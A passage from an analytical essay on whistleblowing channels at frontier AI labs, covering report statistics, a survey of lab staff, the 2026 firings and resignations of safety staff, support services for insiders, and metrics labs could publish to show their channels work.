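A large company with 200 sites could run a much better test by advertising its hotline heavily at 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing fines and lawsuits between the two groups over the next few years. AI labs can't copy the original study because there are too few of them for a meaningful correlation, and the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But a lab could send reminders about its channel to randomly chosen teams and see whether they report more than the others.

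### Anonymous reports and reports to the SEC

NAVEX also publishes yearly figures on the outcomes of its customers' investigations. Investigators have regularly substantiated named reports more often than anonymous ones, though they still substantiate a large share of the latter.

A lower substantiation rate for anonymous reports doesn't mean that anonymous reporters are less honest. Suppose 60% of both named and anonymous reports are true, and investigators can prove 80% of the true named reports but only 60% of the true anonymous ones, because they can't question the reporter. They will then substantiate 48% of named reports and 36% of anonymous ones. A two-way mailbox should narrow this gap by letting investigators question anonymous reporters.

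Employees who go to the authorities have usually raised the matter with their employer first. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower has reported that about three-quarters of its award recipients who worked for the company they reported had raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. This is good evidence against some companies' fear that awards will tempt employees to bypass them.

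The share of SEC whistleblower award recipients who first reported internally is a poor measure of how well internal channels work, because someone whose company fixed the problem usually has no reason to go to the SEC. If 30 of 40 recipients had first reported internally, those channels could have failed 30 times in 50 reports or 30 times in 5,000.

### Surveys of lab staff

AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any core question, including the one about their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or sample size seem to be public yet.

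AIWI has to confirm that survey respondents work at a lab without learning who they are. It recruits through routes it can partly verify, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI probably means that it doesn't collect identifying metadata, but it should clarify this because a nervous employee may notice the contradiction.

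Selection bias will be a bigger problem than impostors. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are more likely than their colleagues to have a concern, so the results may exaggerate distrust. They have probably also looked up their company's channel, so the results may understate how many employees don't know it exists. Counts will be more useful than percentages. If 40 people at one lab say they don't know how to report a danger, the lab has at least 40 such employees, even if they aren't typical of its staff.

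In its campaign for published policies, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know about or understand their company's internal system. This evidence is a reason to run a proper survey but can't replace one, because AIWI helps people with concerns, who have had more trouble with these systems than most employees.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study that found AI workers keeping quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations, with a headline figure of 82%. However, "AI workers" is a much broader group than frontier lab staff, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still file a report afterwards.

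Questionnaires may also miss concerns that people reveal when they talk. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin et al., 2026) studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 first interviews, depending on what counts as favourable, an employee who had rated a theme favourably voiced a substantive concern about it. Even in the interviews, employees softened what they said. The study covered only one firm, which was not an AI lab, but a lab that reports that 90% of its staff "trust" the channel should also have someone interview a few dozen of them.

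The labs themselves must know how often people use their channels, but they still don't publish the figures.

### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

News stories can't fill this gap, because a concern that a lab resolves quietly seldom becomes news. They do offer a few detailed cases.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination, which she denies, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

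Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will learn from it. Outsiders can't judge whether Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation, but dated records could help a court considerably. They would show when the discrimination complaint arrived, whether the people handling it knew of her objections, and how OpenAI treated other executives accused of the same thing. Beiermeister objected inside the company, but the public accounts don't establish whether she made a formal report to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

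Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three more safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

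The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that former colleagues are now afraid to. Their account of this fear is second-hand, because they had already left. They also mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that open disagreement had been common. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

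*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. If OpenAI's account is right, the firings don't prove this, since a company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But OpenAI investigated its own employees, decided the case itself, and hasn't said publicly what they did wrong. Staff who talk to evaluators as part of their work now have to guess what they may say, and more of them will soon face this problem because of the embedded evaluators.

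Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a different kind of case because he did not accuse the company of any particular act. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead to cut corners later.

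The interview and the news report don't establish whether Coxon raised any of this internally. Anthropic's published channel would have been of little use to him, since it handles breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and he wasn't alleging one. He was warning about the direction of a whole industry, which no hotline can investigate, though some coverage called him a whistleblower. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gave up the chance of a great deal of money but had less to lose than Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI.

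David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company after three and a half years and published his criticism in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and thought rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he wrote that the company's habit of fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as its systems improve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

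It is also unknown whether Robinson used the Integrity Line. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broad enough to cover his, but it is hard to see how Compliance would review a whole culture or what it would tell him afterward.

AIWI has collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous insiders at AI and other large technology companies. By its account, one insider's testimony shaped online safety laws in the EU and the UK, and another's reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. AIWI chose the cases, and it is hard to measure how much one witness changed a law. Both insiders went to lawmakers or regulators, so neither case is evidence that internal channels work.

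### Getting advice before reporting

Some insiders want to find out whether their concerns are justified before they tell anyone at work. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts their questions to independent experts without requiring the insiders to share confidential information. Insiders can reach AIWI through the messaging app Signal, encrypted email or a form on the Tor network.

The researcher whose managers deleted a worrying test result could ask a biosecurity expert whether such a score would alarm him, and whether a safety summary that omitted it would be misleading. If he said the score was unremarkable, she would have avoided accusing her managers over nothing. If it alarmed him, she would have some answer to a worry most federal employees share, that they lack enough proof. She would need to phrase the question carefully, because her lab may be the only one that runs the test, and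 describing it could reveal which lab she meant. Under a policy like OpenAI's, telling an outside expert too much could be misconduct.

It is usually safer to show the details to a lawyer. What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is normally privileged, and the trade-secret exemption for reporting suspected violations covers disclosures to lawyers as well as to the government. Because the exemption may not cover dangers that break no law, the researcher should first describe the problem in general terms and ask what more she may reveal.

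Several nonprofits help whistleblowers with legal costs. Whistleblower Aid provides free legal representation, and The Signals Network gives selected whistleblowers legal and other help. Legal defence funds pay fees for people whose cases they accept. Such help would cover most of the legal bill that makes a departing employee hesitate to refuse a silencing agreement, but it wouldn't replace her salary or equity. Another nonprofit, Psst, lets insiders deposit information in an encrypted store and looks for others with the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This could help members of a small team if a second person also makes a deposit.

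There are no good public figures on how many lab employees use these services, or on whether those who do fare better.

### How to read a lab's numbers

Ethical Systems points out that many reports can mean a lot of misconduct, while few can mean that employees think reporting is futile. Suppose two labs each have 2,000 employees and each received 10 safety reports last year. At one, 12 employees saw something seriously worrying and 10 of them reported it. At the other, 200 saw something and 10 reported it. Both labs would publish the same total, though the second missed 95% of the warnings its staff could have given.

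NAVEX's customers typically receive about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a lab with 2,000 people should expect around 30, most of them about personnel matters. If it received two, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. There is no comparable benchmark for warnings about dangerous models.

To let outsiders tell a safe lab from a silent one, a lab would have to publish figures like these:

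| Figure | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Reports per 100 people entitled to use the channel | Whether people use it much less than at other companies |
| Safety concerns, counted separately from personnel complaints | Whether a busy channel ever receives warnings of danger |
| Results of an anonymous outside survey: who knows the channel, who saw a serious problem, who reported it | Whether few reports mean few problems |
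| Share of reporters who stayed anonymous | Whether people are willing to give their names |
| Typical time to a reply and to a decision | Whether reports sit unread |
| Share of reports substantiated, and share that changed a decision | Whether reporting leads to anything |
| Share of named reporters who left within a year, compared with colleagues in similar jobs | Whether the company may be pushing reporters out |
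| Known cases in which a reporter later went to an authority or the press | How often the internal channel failed to satisfy someone |

The survey is the most important item because only it includes people who stayed silent. The Merit Systems Protection Board already surveys federal employees on whether they have seen wrongdoing and whether they reported it, and an outside body could survey lab staff in the same way. Labs also need to count both substantiated reports and changed decisions, because a review like OpenAI's can change a decision without finding that anyone broke a rule.

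Welch would like companies' reporting data to be public but doubts it ever will be, according to FA Magazine's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right*. He thinks boards, at least, should demand the data, which a lab's board could do at its next meeting.

The small number of reports will limit all of this. If a lab normally substantiates 40% of safety reports and receives three in a year, there is a 22% chance it will substantiate none, so one bad year is weak evidence of a problem. Three-year totals would be more reliable and would also make it harder to work out who had reported what.

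An outside auditor could learn more by testing the channel. With the board's permission, the auditor would plant a problem, such as a missing test result in a safety file, report it anonymously, and record who replied, how soon, and whether the report reached the directors. The auditor could also check whether anyone had searched the access logs to identify who sent the report. Such a test wouldn't show how managers treat a real employee whose name they know; only the figures on departures could begin to show that.
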